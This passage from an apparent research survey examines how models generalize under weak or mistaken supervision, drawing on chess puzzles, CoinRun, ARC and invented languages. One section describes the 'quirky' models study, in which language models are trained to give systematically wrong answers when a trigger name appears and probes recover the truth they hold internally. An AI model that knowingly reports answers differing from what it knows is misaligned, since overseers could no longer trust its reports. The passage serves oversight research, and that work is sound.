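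### When the supervisor is wrong

Most of these experiments used correct rewards. The coin always earned points and the wall never did, but the training levels didn't show which of the two mattered. Shah and colleagues also distinguish incorrect feedback from feedback that fits several goals. The programmer's problem involves both, because her short programs fit two rules and she misjudges some of the long ones.

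One of Shah and colleagues' own examples comes closer to her situation. An agent has to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and in training it often has a partner that knows the order, so following the partner and visiting the spheres in the right order call for the same behaviour. When the researchers substituted a partner that always chose the wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could see the penalties it was receiving. They had designed many of their examples to fail, but not this one. The partner guided the agent and didn't control the rewards, but the agent had learned to copy a source that had always been right, as a student might learn to copy its supervisor.

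The remedies could also make the problem worse if the supervisor makes mistakes. Suppose a CoinRun supervisor can see only the end of the level and rewards the agent for arriving there. Her rewards are correct only when the coin is there too, so adding levels with a moved coin would give the agent more practice at ignoring the coin.

Minimax regret could make this worse. An agent that stopped to fetch a distant coin and never reached the end would get no reward from this supervisor, so it would appear to have high regret. The adversary would choose more levels like that until the agent learned to run to the end. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels, and they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in those same levels.

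An instruction-conditioned version of CoinRun could test this directly, though the design suggested here is not a published experiment. Each level would come with one of two commands, "coin" or "end". In short levels, the coin's position would vary and the supervisor would see the whole level, so the agent could learn what both commands mean. In long levels, the supervisor would see only the end and would reward the agent for reaching it, whatever the command. The experimenter would then give the agent the command "coin" in new long levels, with the coin off the direct route, and count how often it fetched the coin, ran to the end without it, or did neither. A second agent, trained with correct rewards in both short and long levels, would provide the strong ceiling.

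## What have formal puzzles and games shown?

### Chess puzzles with a weak supervisor

Most of the game-playing agents described so far learned from correct rewards. Burns and colleagues instead trained a student model on labels from a supervisor model that makes mistakes, using chess puzzles from the website Lichess. Each puzzle consists of a position and the best sequence of moves from there. The model reads the moves that led to the position and must write the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers, then labelled another 50,000 for the student with the moves it predicted.

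In chess, the PGR (the share of the gap between supervisor and strong ceiling that the student closes) was near zero with the smallest supervisors. It was higher with larger supervisors, and could exceed 40% when the student was not much larger than its supervisor. But for any given supervisor, larger students had a lower PGR. On the language tasks, the PGR instead tended to rise with student size, and was often above 50% for the largest students. A wider gap between supervisor and student therefore seems to be a problem in chess, but not necessarily on language tasks.

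Part of the fall in PGR on chess puzzles could occur simply because larger students have higher ceilings. Suppose a supervisor solves 10% of the puzzles and its students solve 16%, whatever their size. If the ceiling is 40% for a medium-sized student and 70% for a large one, the PGR falls from 20% to 10%, even though the two students are equally accurate. With the smallest supervisors, accuracy did stay roughly flat as student size increased.

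It is less clear why the larger students gained so little, since the pretraining data for the GPT-4 family included many chess games in standard notation, all by players rated 1800 or higher. The moves in these games are not always the best ones, but they are examples of competent play. If pretraining leakage were enough to produce a high PGR, chess should have been one of the easier tasks.

One possible explanation is that the weak labels gave the student little new information. On a language task, the student learns from the labels which question to answer. In chess, the transcript already makes it clear that the task is to give the next move, and a pretrained model can do this without further training. Some students trained by much weaker supervisors even solved fewer puzzles than the same model did before any training on puzzles.

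The PGR can hide this kind of damage. If the supervisor solves 10% of puzzles, the ceiling is 70%, and training lowers the student's score from 40% to 30%, the PGR is still 20/60, or 33%. Experimenters should therefore also report the student's score before training.

The number of possible answers may also contribute. Random guessing is right half the time on a two-choice question, but only about 3% of the time when choosing among 30 legal moves. A poor supervisor's labels can therefore be much less informative in chess. As on the language tasks, larger students agreed with their supervisors less often, but with so many legal moves, less copying doesn't guarantee better play.

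Since small gaps worked better than large ones, Burns and colleagues tried crossing the large gaps in several steps. A small model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled new puzzles for a third, which did the same for the final student. This *bootstrapping* raised the PGR, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. In preliminary tests it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a larger gap had not lowered the PGR on those tasks.

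Bootstrapping can help only if each model corrects some of the previous one's mistakes. In the word-list domain, if every model in the chain learned to stop after two words, the final student would do the same.

### From easy puzzles to hard ones

In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues tested an obstacle other than weak labels by training models on correct answers to easy puzzles only. Lichess rates its puzzles' difficulty by treating each attempt as a game between a person and the puzzle. The training puzzles were rated below a cut-off that ranged from 800 to 1300, and the hard test puzzles were rated above 2000.

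The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the ones they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On the hard puzzles, they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse. The supervisor made no mistakes, so supervision errors can't explain the lack of improvement on hard puzzles. A student that fails on hard cases after weak supervision might therefore have failed even if all its labels on easy cases had been correct.

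The ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty for the model because they reflect how hard people find the whole sequence of moves, while the model has to find only the first. A puzzle that is easy for people may also be hard for a model. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues defined difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer a question. Large models trained only on easy questions often did well on the full test.

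A generator can set the difficulty directly, which removes some of this uncertainty. *Extrapolation by Association* found that training on a related task can help a model with the harder levels.

### Outplaying the players in the training data

A model can also become better than the players it learned from without being told which moves are best. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the text of chess games from Lichess, one character at a time. Each model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included no board or list of rules, so the models had to learn legal moves from the transcripts. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

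The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass the players in its data.

The improvement depended on how the models chose their moves. A language model gives each possible continuation a probability, and a setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the model favours the most likely ones. Usually, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while near 0 the model almost always chooses the most likely move.

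Suppose three players face the same position. Each plays the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a blunder that the other two never make. A model that has learned from all three equally will give the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%. Lowering the temperature changes its choices as follows:

| Temperature | Best move | Each of the three blunders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
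| 0.5 | 57% | 14% |
| Close to 0 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the program squares the probabilities to get 0.16 for the best move and 0.04 for each blunder, so it plays the best move about 57% of the time (0.16/0.28). At a temperature close to 0, the model almost always plays the move with the highest probability, which amounts to taking a vote among the players. Here that is the best move, even though every player gets this position wrong more often than right.

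The same method fails when the players tend to make the same blunder. If all three play the same bad move 60% of the time, the model gives that move a probability of 60%. At a temperature close to 0, it then plays the move nearly every time, so it does worse in this position than any of the players.

Zhang and colleagues prove that in their idealized setting, a model that reproduces the mixture of its sources at a temperature of 1 can't do better than the best of them, because its score is the average of theirs. They also prove that a low temperature can help when the source is a single expert whose mistakes are random, or a group in which each expert is good at different positions and plays randomly elsewhere. In the group, the informed choice gets more probability than any other.

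In the experiments, most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. For the model with a limit of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to almost 0 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake, and that different players make different mistakes.

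Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its training games were less varied. Moves in common positions did become more uniform as the rating limit rose. But players may choose the same move because it is good or because they share a misconception, and this measure doesn't distinguish the two. The measure also covers mainly openings and endgames, since few positions from the middle of a game occur often enough to compare.

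Voting explains less of the improvement in the weak-to-strong experiment, because one supervisor labelled every puzzle with the move to which it gave the highest probability. There were no other labellers whose answers could cancel out its mistakes. The student could still benefit if the supervisor got some positions right and similar ones wrong. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their results show only that errors were removed and provide no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

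### Reading what the model knows

When a chess student model plays its supervisor's bad move, the move doesn't show whether the model internally represented a better one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested a way to find out from a model's internal activity. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets of two-choice questions. The training label was correct if the question contained the name "Alice" and followed a systematic mistake if it contained "Bob".

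In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For 45 + 36, Alice accepts only the correct answer, 81, while Bob accepts only 91. The model has to keep track of the correct answer for Alice, and the easiest way to produce Bob's mistake is to start from that same answer.

The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from the model's internal activity whether a statement is true. In the most demanding test, they trained each probe only on Alice's easy questions and then used it on Bob's hard ones. For addition, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number. Because Alice's answers are correct, at least two rules fit the probe's training data, "is this true?" and "will the model say it is true?", but they give different results on Bob's questions.

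The output of the best kind of probe mostly matched the truth, with an average AUROC of 0.79. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's own labels scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's questions scored 0.87, so the best probe recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. On the five arithmetic datasets, where a program can compute every answer, it recovered between 49% (subtraction) and 88% (multiplication) of the gap.

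The PGR was misleading on some of the other datasets. On questions about who wrote a book, the floor and the ceiling were both about 0.64, and the best probe had a PGR of −2.76. When the floor and ceiling are that close, a tiny difference in score can produce a large PGR, positive or negative.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the results also depended on which layer the researchers probed. Probes in the middle layers usually followed the correct answer, but some in later layers followed the answer the model was about to give. An experimenter who probed only the later layers might conclude that the model no longer represented the correct answer, even though it could still be read from earlier layers.

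This result supports Christiano's distinction between knowing and reporting, because it shows that a model can retain usable information about the truth while giving a different answer. In the word-list domain, a researcher could ask student A whether "wug dax lof" turns 3 1 4 2 into 3 2 4, then use a probe to look for signs of the intended answer even if the student says no.

However, the experiment favoured the probes. Fine-tuning had taught the models the correct answers to hard questions under Alice's name, which a weak supervisor could not have done. The names also marked exactly when the model should answer wrongly. A student that learned only from a mistaken supervisor might never compute the right answer, leaving nothing for a probe to detect. Even a perfect probe would help people recover the truth but would not make the model's own answers follow their intentions.

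### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct answer can be misleading too, if the student reached it by a rule the designer didn't intend. The early ARC puzzles are a good test of this. Unlike the games in ARC-AGI-3, they are static. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles based on concepts such as "inside" and "above". They asked three models for the output grid and the rule, then judged whether each rule matched the one the puzzle's designer had in mind. OpenAI's o3 got 76% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The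 figure was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of a row. The models received colours as numbers, and Claude's rule was, roughly, to take the least common numbers, sort them and return the second smallest. Both rules give 5 on a row coded 3 5 8, but on 5 3 8 the intended answer is 3 and Claude's rule still gives 5. The numbers were arbitrary labels for the colours, but Claude's rule treated their order as meaningful. Claude's rule still fit all the examples and happened to give the right answer on the test.

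The comparison with people has some weaknesses. People saw coloured pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would use similar shortcuts with numbers instead. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers, so the true share of unintended rules may be higher than 7%. A stated rule might not be the one a model actually used, although the models' grids matched their stated rules in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

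When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, accuracy understated how well they grasped the intended rules, whereas in the other format it had overstated this. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. Like student B in the word-list example, it often understood what to do but couldn't carry it out.

More recent models have the same problem, according to Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 ARC puzzles with generators and verifiers. For each puzzle, a model had to do five things besides solving it:

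- write a program that carries out the rule
- decide which of five new pairs follow the rule
- create a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five extra tests on 21% to 58%. Each model's rate dropped by 25 to 52 percentage points. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests 1% to 8% of the time. The new puzzles were probably harder, and some of the models had likely trained on the old ones.

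Much of the drop comes from having to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 80% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 33% of the time. To account for this, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had already passed every test. Five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for one kind of test repeated five times. Varying the tests therefore revealed modestly more failures.

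The models also often made mistakes about a rule after writing a program that applied it correctly to the puzzle's examples. An intent test that checks understanding by asking a student to state the rule can therefore miss failures to apply it.

The models had particular trouble recognizing human mistakes. On the new puzzles, they accepted between 47% and 71% of the wrong answers that people had made or designed. The best model, GPT-5.4, accepted none of the wrong answers from deliberately damaged verifiers. This is a concern for intent tests because a model may be most likely to accept the kinds of mistakes that a human supervisor makes. But some of the human answers may have followed another rule that also fits the examples, in which case the model was wrong only by the designer's standard.

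The designer's choice can greatly affect the score. In one puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid has one grey cell, whose position determines the colour of the whole row. One published generator makes only three-by-three grids like those in the examples. Another also makes wider grids, where the colour depends on whether the grey cell is in the left, middle or right part of the row. Both are consistent with the examples. When Beger and colleagues tested the models' programs on problems from the broader set of generators, accuracy fell to about 3%. This is weak evidence that the models misunderstood the puzzles, because the examples gave them little reason to expect the broader rules.

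### Better play and better obedience

Neither the chess experiments nor the ARC puzzles test whether a student will keep following an instruction when its supervisor misjudges whether the instruction was followed. The chess experiments have a weak supervisor, but there is little doubt about the goal. The goal is uncertain in the ARC puzzles, but no supervisor tells the solver what she wants.

Burns and colleagues hoped that a student would learn its supervisor's intent without copying the supervisor's mistakes. In their chess experiment, the intent was always to find the best move. A student could do better by calculating further ahead or by relying on what it had learned from stronger players, without modeling anyone's wishes. Its score is therefore good evidence of whether it copied bad moves, but not of whether it would follow an instruction that conflicted with playing well.

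One of the *Transcendence* models was trained on chess games by players rated up to 1000, and at a low temperature it plays at around 1500. Suppose a chess teacher had trained it. If she wanted the strongest possible player, the model has done better than she could have expected. If she wanted a practice partner that makes beginners' mistakes, it has failed, and every further improvement in its play makes it less suitable. Its moves are the same in both cases, so a chess rating can't show whether the model has done what she intended.

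## What have invented languages and fictional facts shown?

The supervisor in a chess experiment can intend little beyond good moves, because the goal of the game is fixed. Test designers have more freedom with language. They can write sentences that fit two different rules, invent a language and explain it in English, or make up a world of facts and decide which simulated teachers know each fact. Researchers have tried all three, but mostly to study what models learn from text and seldom to test whether models follow anyone's intent.

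### When two rules fit the same sentences

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether models learn grammatical rules or much cruder ones. Their program generated English sentences for 20 classification tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. In one task, every training sentence labelled 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 have neither. A model can classify all of these correctly by checking either the main verb's ending or the presence of "the". In the test sentences, the two features never occur together, so the model's answers show which rule it learned.

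The score runs from 1, if the model always follows the grammatical rule, to −1, if it always follows the surface rule. A score near 0 is harder to interpret, since the model could be mixing the two rules or following neither.

The researchers pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. Before comparing the rules, they checked that each model could learn each feature by itself from unambiguous examples, and they left out the results of models that couldn't. Like a strong ceiling, passing this check shows that a model can find the main verb, even if it looks for "the" instead.

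Most models passed, even with little pretraining. But when the training data fitted both rules, every version pretrained on 1 billion words or fewer clearly favored surface rules overall. Only the public version often followed the grammatical rule, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. The models therefore needed much less pretraining to recognize grammatical features than to begin relying on them.

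Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few of the training sentences with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule. The more text a model had read, the fewer of these it needed:

| Words of pretraining | Share of disambiguating examples at which the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
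| About 30 billion | already partway there with none |

In a task that paired irregular past-tense verbs with capitalized words, the public version needed only 10 such examples among 10,000. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the levels had a similar effect. However, these examples had correct labels. A weak supervisor might label the same sentences by the surface rule, and the experiment doesn't show how many such mistakes would lead a model to learn that rule instead.

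The results also depended heavily on the rival rule. Even without any disambiguating examples, most models ignored sentence length, but they strongly tended to use capitalization and, to a lesser extent, particular words and their order. A test that pits the intended rule against "long sentences get a 1" is therefore easy. Designers should first find out which wrong rules their model tends to learn.

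As in the earlier tests of BERT, nothing told the model which rule anyone meant, so the results show only its default.

### How much text does it take to learn the right rule?

BERT nearly always formed questions by the main-clause rule, but it had been trained on over 3 billion words. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks from scratch on 9.6 million words of speech to children, which is closer to a child's experience. They gave the networks six possible questions for each statement and recorded which one each network assigned the highest probability.

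One statement was "The dog who has seen a boy did try", which gives the question "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" For statements like this, the networks most often chose the pattern "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which moves the first auxiliary to the front and deletes the main auxiliary. They chose a question based entirely on sentence structure only 26% or 27% of the time, depending on the type of network. Two of the six options fit that description, so random choice would have given 33%.

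These results seem to support Chomsky's side of the argument. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) studied question formation and three other phenomena, including the contraction "wanna". English speakers can turn "Who do you want to kiss?" into "Who do you wanna kiss?", but not "Who do you want to laugh?" into "Who do you wanna laugh?" Nobody explains this to children, yet by about age four they judge such sentences much as adults do.

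Yang and colleagues trained several kinds of model on 10 to 100 million words of transcribed speech and simple writing. The neural networks did better than chance after only 10 million words, which counts against the claim that learners need innate syntax to find the right rule. But as the amount of text grew, they learned less efficiently than children do. Neither the quantity of text nor the number of direct examples could explain the difference. Because children and models took different tests, the comparison shows a trend rather than the exact size of the gap.

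The networks in the two studies were trained on about the same amount of text, but differences in the text and the tests may explain why one group failed and the other beat chance. Yang and colleagues included subtitles and written stories in the training text, and their test sentences come in pairs, one right and one wrong. Yedetore and colleagues suggest that their test, which offers six options, may be stricter than the usual choice between two. The networks that beat chance could also still have made many errors.

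In the 2026 study, Yang and colleagues built three biases into their models, two specific to language and one more general. The biases made the models better at grammar overall but did not consistently help with the four phenomena. A student's general skill in a language is therefore a poor guide to which rule it will extend to rare cases, so anyone designing an intent test has to test the particular rule they care about.

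### Following instructions in a language that doesn't exist

In all of these experiments, the model had to infer the rule from text or labels. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) instead explained their rules in English and gave no examples of correct output. To test the claim that language models only reuse surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, they looked for rules whose correct output would be very improbable as ordinary text. The rules also had to require only language skills, which excluded counting and arithmetic.

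The simplest test used pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as "qw" and "jx". Each model wrote stories under three conditions. In one, the prompt just asked for a story in English. In another, it also contained a list of rare letter pairs but still asked for an English story. In the third, it described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely repeated whatever was in the prompt, the last two conditions would give similar results. The median share of rare pairs in the stories was very different:

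| | English story | English story, pairs listed in the prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |

The list had a small effect even when the model wasn't supposed to use it, but the instruction had a far larger one. The exception was Llama 3, the only model without further training to follow instructions. Its stories in the "new language" had hardly any rare pairs and did not differ reliably from its English stories with the list in the prompt.

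In another test, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to each main verb and mark it with "-qw". When the prompt also required the two verbs to be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less related verbs but marked fewer verbs correctly.

The hardest rules involved translating between two invented systems. In one system, "-qw" marks the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the other, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future, so a model that copies "-qw" unchanged turns a past event into a future one. This task combined about 15 such constraints, and every model's answers were closer to the answer key than random strings were. A second translation task required digits and punctuation marks that did not appear in the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 had 0. Qwen3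 sometimes matched the key exactly.

To check whether the models could have seen the answers, the researchers searched eight open training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. Only one string appeared, in unrelated contexts and one to four times in each corpus that contained it. They also checked which token the corpora would predict after 12 versions of the translation prompts. For one version, the predicted token appears in the right answer, but in a different position.

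This makes simple recall unlikely, though the authors acknowledge that it can't rule out exposure. The search was also least informative about Qwen, the model that did best, because its training data, unlike OLMo's, are not public. No string search could remove the models' habit of following instructions.

Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that surface patterns alone can't explain some outputs. They can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model missed the rule or understood it but couldn't produce the right form. The prompts in the story test also differed in more than the role of the list, and the translation keys may not be the only acceptable answers. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their failures don't show what current systems can do.

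In one exploratory result, writing a story in rare letter pairs was the third hardest of the seven rules for most models, behind only the translations, although it has a single main constraint. Unfamiliar symbols seem to make a task harder even when the rule is simple. A designer who invents a strange notation to keep out latent answers may also lower the student's ability, so she needs to measure the strong ceiling in the same notation.

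This tests whether models obey a stated instruction, which the experiments with ambiguous labels did not give. But it has no weak supervisor. Nobody trained the models on mistaken labels, so nothing pulled them away from the instruction.

### Known languages and new ones

Zimmerman and colleagues invented their languages for the experiment, but people have also invented languages for other purposes, such as Esperanto for international communication and Klingon for *Star Trek*. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collected sentences in 21 such languages with English translations and tested 12 models on translating in both directions. It scored each translation out of 100 by how much it overlapped with a reference translation.

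The source of an invented language's vocabulary mattered most. Some invented languages borrow their words from natural ones. A reader who knows English and a little French or Spanish can fairly easily guess the meaning of an Interlingua sentence that begins "Tote le esseres human nasce libere". The same sentence in Kotava, whose vocabulary is made from scratch, begins "Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf", which gives that reader no familiar words to guess from. Models with public weights averaged 35.2 when translating into English from languages with borrowed vocabularies and 14.5 from languages with vocabularies made from scratch. When translating from English, they averaged 21.3 and 9.2, respectively.

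Jeong and colleagues also estimated how much of each language OLMo 2 had seen by searching its pretraining data for eight-token sequences. For languages with borrowed words, more exposure correlated with better translation (0.73 in one direction and 0.56 in the other). For languages made from scratch, exposure made little difference. So even if a designer finds none of her invented sentences in the training data, the student may still partly understand the language if its words resemble real ones.

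The two kinds of language also differed in how quickly a model learned them. Jeong and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B for about a million tokens on each of the eight languages with enough data. Its score for translating into Esperanto rose from 49.5 to 54.3, and its score for Klingon rose from 7.9 to 56.5. In the languages made from scratch, scores stayed low for the first 16,000 tokens and then climbed steeply. If an intent test stopped training before that climb, researchers could wrongly conclude that the student hadn't understood its supervisor when it just hadn't learned the language yet.

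This contrast rests on only two languages made from scratch, Klingon and Tolkien's Quenya. Lojban and Toki Pona officially count as borrowed, but their scores also started low and rose a lot, so the recognizability of the words is probably what matters. Toki Pona has only about 130 words and combines them to express other meanings. When the untrained model translated "My hovercraft is full of eels", it left the word "eels" in English. After training on about 260,000 tokens, it wrote that "my water-moving house has a rope fish", which is close to the reference translation.

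*ConlangBench* contains only languages that already existed. Taguchi and Sproat (2025) specified nine new grammars in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*. Eight were inspired by real languages such as Welsh and Turkish, and the ninth combined features that rarely or never occur together. The models had to rearrange English words and add labels for features such as tense and case, but they did not have to learn new vocabulary.

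Even so, the models tended to make more mistakes with rare word orders, even though putting the object first and the subject last is no more complicated to describe than putting the subject first and the verb last. The average error rate was about 28% for the grammar based on Welsh and 85% for the rare combination. The correlation between rarity and errors was weak, and the hardest grammar also had more complex word forms, so rarity is only part of the explanation.

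A designer can reduce this problem by giving examples. With a summary of the grammar and four worked examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error rate fell from 54% to 15%, so a test without them would have seriously underestimated what the model could do.

Neither study separates intent from knowledge very well. In *ConlangBench*, a bad translation usually means the model doesn't know the language. Taguchi and Sproat did state what they wanted, but one of them wrote the answer key by hand, so their domain has no program to generate and mark more cases. Both studies are more useful for choosing a language than for testing a supervisor.

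### Experts who each know part of a fictional world

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, simulated the teachers as well as the subject. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model outperforms every source it learned from:

model's average score > highest average score of any single expert

For example, the chess model that learned from players rated up to 1000 played at around 1500. Nobody can list exactly what each chess player knows, but Abreu and colleagues built a world in which such a list was possible.

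They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o-mini replace the names with fictional ones. Each fact connects two names by a relation, such as a person to their country of birth. The network still has a realistic structure, but no model can have been trained on the facts in it.

Each simulated expert has a copy of the network with some of the facts wrong. An expert's *coverage* is the share of facts that its copy has right. Each wrong fact has another name of the same type in place of the true one, such as one country instead of another. The experts write paragraphs in simple sentences, and the student model, usually GPT-2, trains on them. A program then removes the final name from every true fact and checks whether the model can fill it in. The paper describes three ways the model can come to get more facts right than the experts.

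In *skill denoising*, all the experts write about everything and make independent errors. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right. For a typical fact, about 20 experts give the right name. If the other 80 are spread over 40 wrong names, only about two experts give each wrong name.

As in chess, this works only at a low temperature and with teachers who make different mistakes. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

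*Skill selection* can work when experts specialize. The paper derives a condition for two experts, a and b, and a model that reproduces the mixture of what they write. Let r be an expert's score on a question and g that expert's share of the training text about it. The model can beat both experts only if

average of (r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) > 0

In words, the expert who is better on a question must also tend to write more about it. Suppose Ann knows chemistry but no law, and Ben knows law but no chemistry. Each would get 50% on a test that is half chemistry and half law. If Ann writes 90% of the text about chemistry and Ben writes 90% of the text about law, the product is 1 × 0.8 for both subjects, and the model gets 90% right. If both write equally about everything, the product is 0 and the model gets 50%, no better than either expert. This gain doesn't require a vote, so it can occur even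 at a temperature of 1.

To test this, Abreu and colleagues divided the network into 5,000 areas and gave each expert a different accuracy in each area. A setting called α controls how far the experts stick to what they know:

probability of writing down a fact = α × (accuracy in that area) + (1 − α)

When an expert knows nothing about an area, it writes nothing about it at α = 1, but at α = 0.8 it writes wrong versions of a fifth of the facts. With enough experts, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the network. The results improved as α approached 1.

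The paper presents selection as a remedy for widely shared misconceptions, but the experiment may not test this fully. As described, the simulation seems to draw each expert's wrong facts separately, so errors could still cancel out. Suppose one expert in a hundred knows an area perfectly and the other 99 know nothing about it. With α = 0.8, the group produces about 20 wrong statements for every right one. If all 99 believed the same wrong thing, the model would probably learn it.

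*Skill generalization* is the only one of the three in which no expert knows the answer. Each expert here knows one area of the network and writes nothing false. Suppose one expert knows who Orla's mother is, and another knows where the mother was born. Neither can say where Orla's mother was born, but the model's training text contains both facts. Abreu and colleagues call this a *two-hop* question because the answer is two links away from Orla.

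A larger model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, trained on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. To learn the format, it also trained on up to 80,000 two-hop facts that a single expert could answer. It learned the single facts almost perfectly. On two-hop questions that no single expert could answer, it got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut such as guessing the most common name of the right type.

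The score rose steadily with the number of two-hop examples in training, but experts with limited knowledge can supply only so many. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%, while varying the wording of the two-hop examples had no effect. Letting the model write out the intermediate name raised it above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the problem back into skill selection, because each step is then a question that some expert can answer.

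The low score without written steps fits what *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* found about models that know two facts but can't combine them. A designer who wants to test intent should therefore let the student write out its steps. Otherwise, many of its failures will happen because it can't combine what it knows.

### Where the experts' knowledge ends

The two-hop version is the only one of the experiments with languages and facts in which the experimenter sets a clear boundary on what each teacher knows. Each expert knows one area and nothing else, and the test questions span more than one area, so the student answers questions that none of its teachers could judge. A program can still mark every answer. The denoising version has no such boundary, because each expert is wrong about a random 80% of the facts.

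But the experts don't want the student model to do anything. They state facts about their own areas and say nothing about others, so they never give the model a wrong answer. A programmer who approves bad software does more harm because she gives the model a wrong answer to copy.

The denoising result shows little about intent either. Training made the right name the most probable one, but nobody had asked the model for the truth rather than, for example, the most common opinion.

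A designer could use the two-stage recipe to turn the fictional network into an intent test, although none of these studies has done so. The supervisor would make a consistent mistake on questions outside her area, such as giving the father's birthplace whenever she is asked for the mother's. Two symbols would replace the letters A and B, one for requesting the true answer and the other for requesting the answer a particular expert would give. The supervisor would put the first symbol on all her labels.

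The designer would count how often the student answers new questions about mothers' birthplaces with the mother's birthplace, the father's, or some other place. The designer should also ask for each fact separately. If the student can name the mother and say where she was born, but gives the father's birthplace when one question requires both steps, it probably learned the mistake from its supervisor.

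## Do results from synthetic domains carry over to natural-language instructions?

Suppose a designer runs the experiment with the fictional world. The supervisor always gives the father's birthplace when the question is about the mother's, and the student gives the mother's anyway, as the designer intended. She would like to conclude that the same training method will keep a programming model writing what customers ask for, even in long programs that its supervisor misjudges. That conclusion depends on transfer from the synthetic domain to instructions in natural language, and "transfer" can mean any of these:

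- Synthetic and natural tests rank models, or training methods, in the same order.
- Training on synthetic tasks improves a model's performance on natural ones.
- The same cause produces a model's behaviour in both.

To choose the better of two training methods, a researcher only needs the synthetic and natural-language domains to rank them the same way. A developer looking for training material would care most about whether practice on synthetic tasks improves performance on natural-language instructions. But to predict what a model will do in programs that nobody can check, a researcher needs to know that the model succeeds or fails in both domains for the same reason.

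### Do synthetic and natural tests rank models alike?

Someone who knows what "jump", "twice" and "turn left" mean can follow the command "turn left after jump twice" without having heard it before. Researchers call this ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts compositional generalization. A student needs it to go from two words to three in the word-list domain. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) examined whether different tests of this ability identify the same models as having it.

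The researchers used four datasets. Programs generated SCAN, where a model turns commands like the one above into sequences of actions, and COGS, where it turns English sentences into logical formulas. People wrote the questions in GeoQuery and Spider, which the model has to translate into database queries. The researchers split the datasets into training and test examples in various ways, such as keeping the longest examples for the test, which gave them 18 tests. For each test, they trained six kinds of model: two pretrained language models, three networks without pretraining, and one model designed for compositional tasks.

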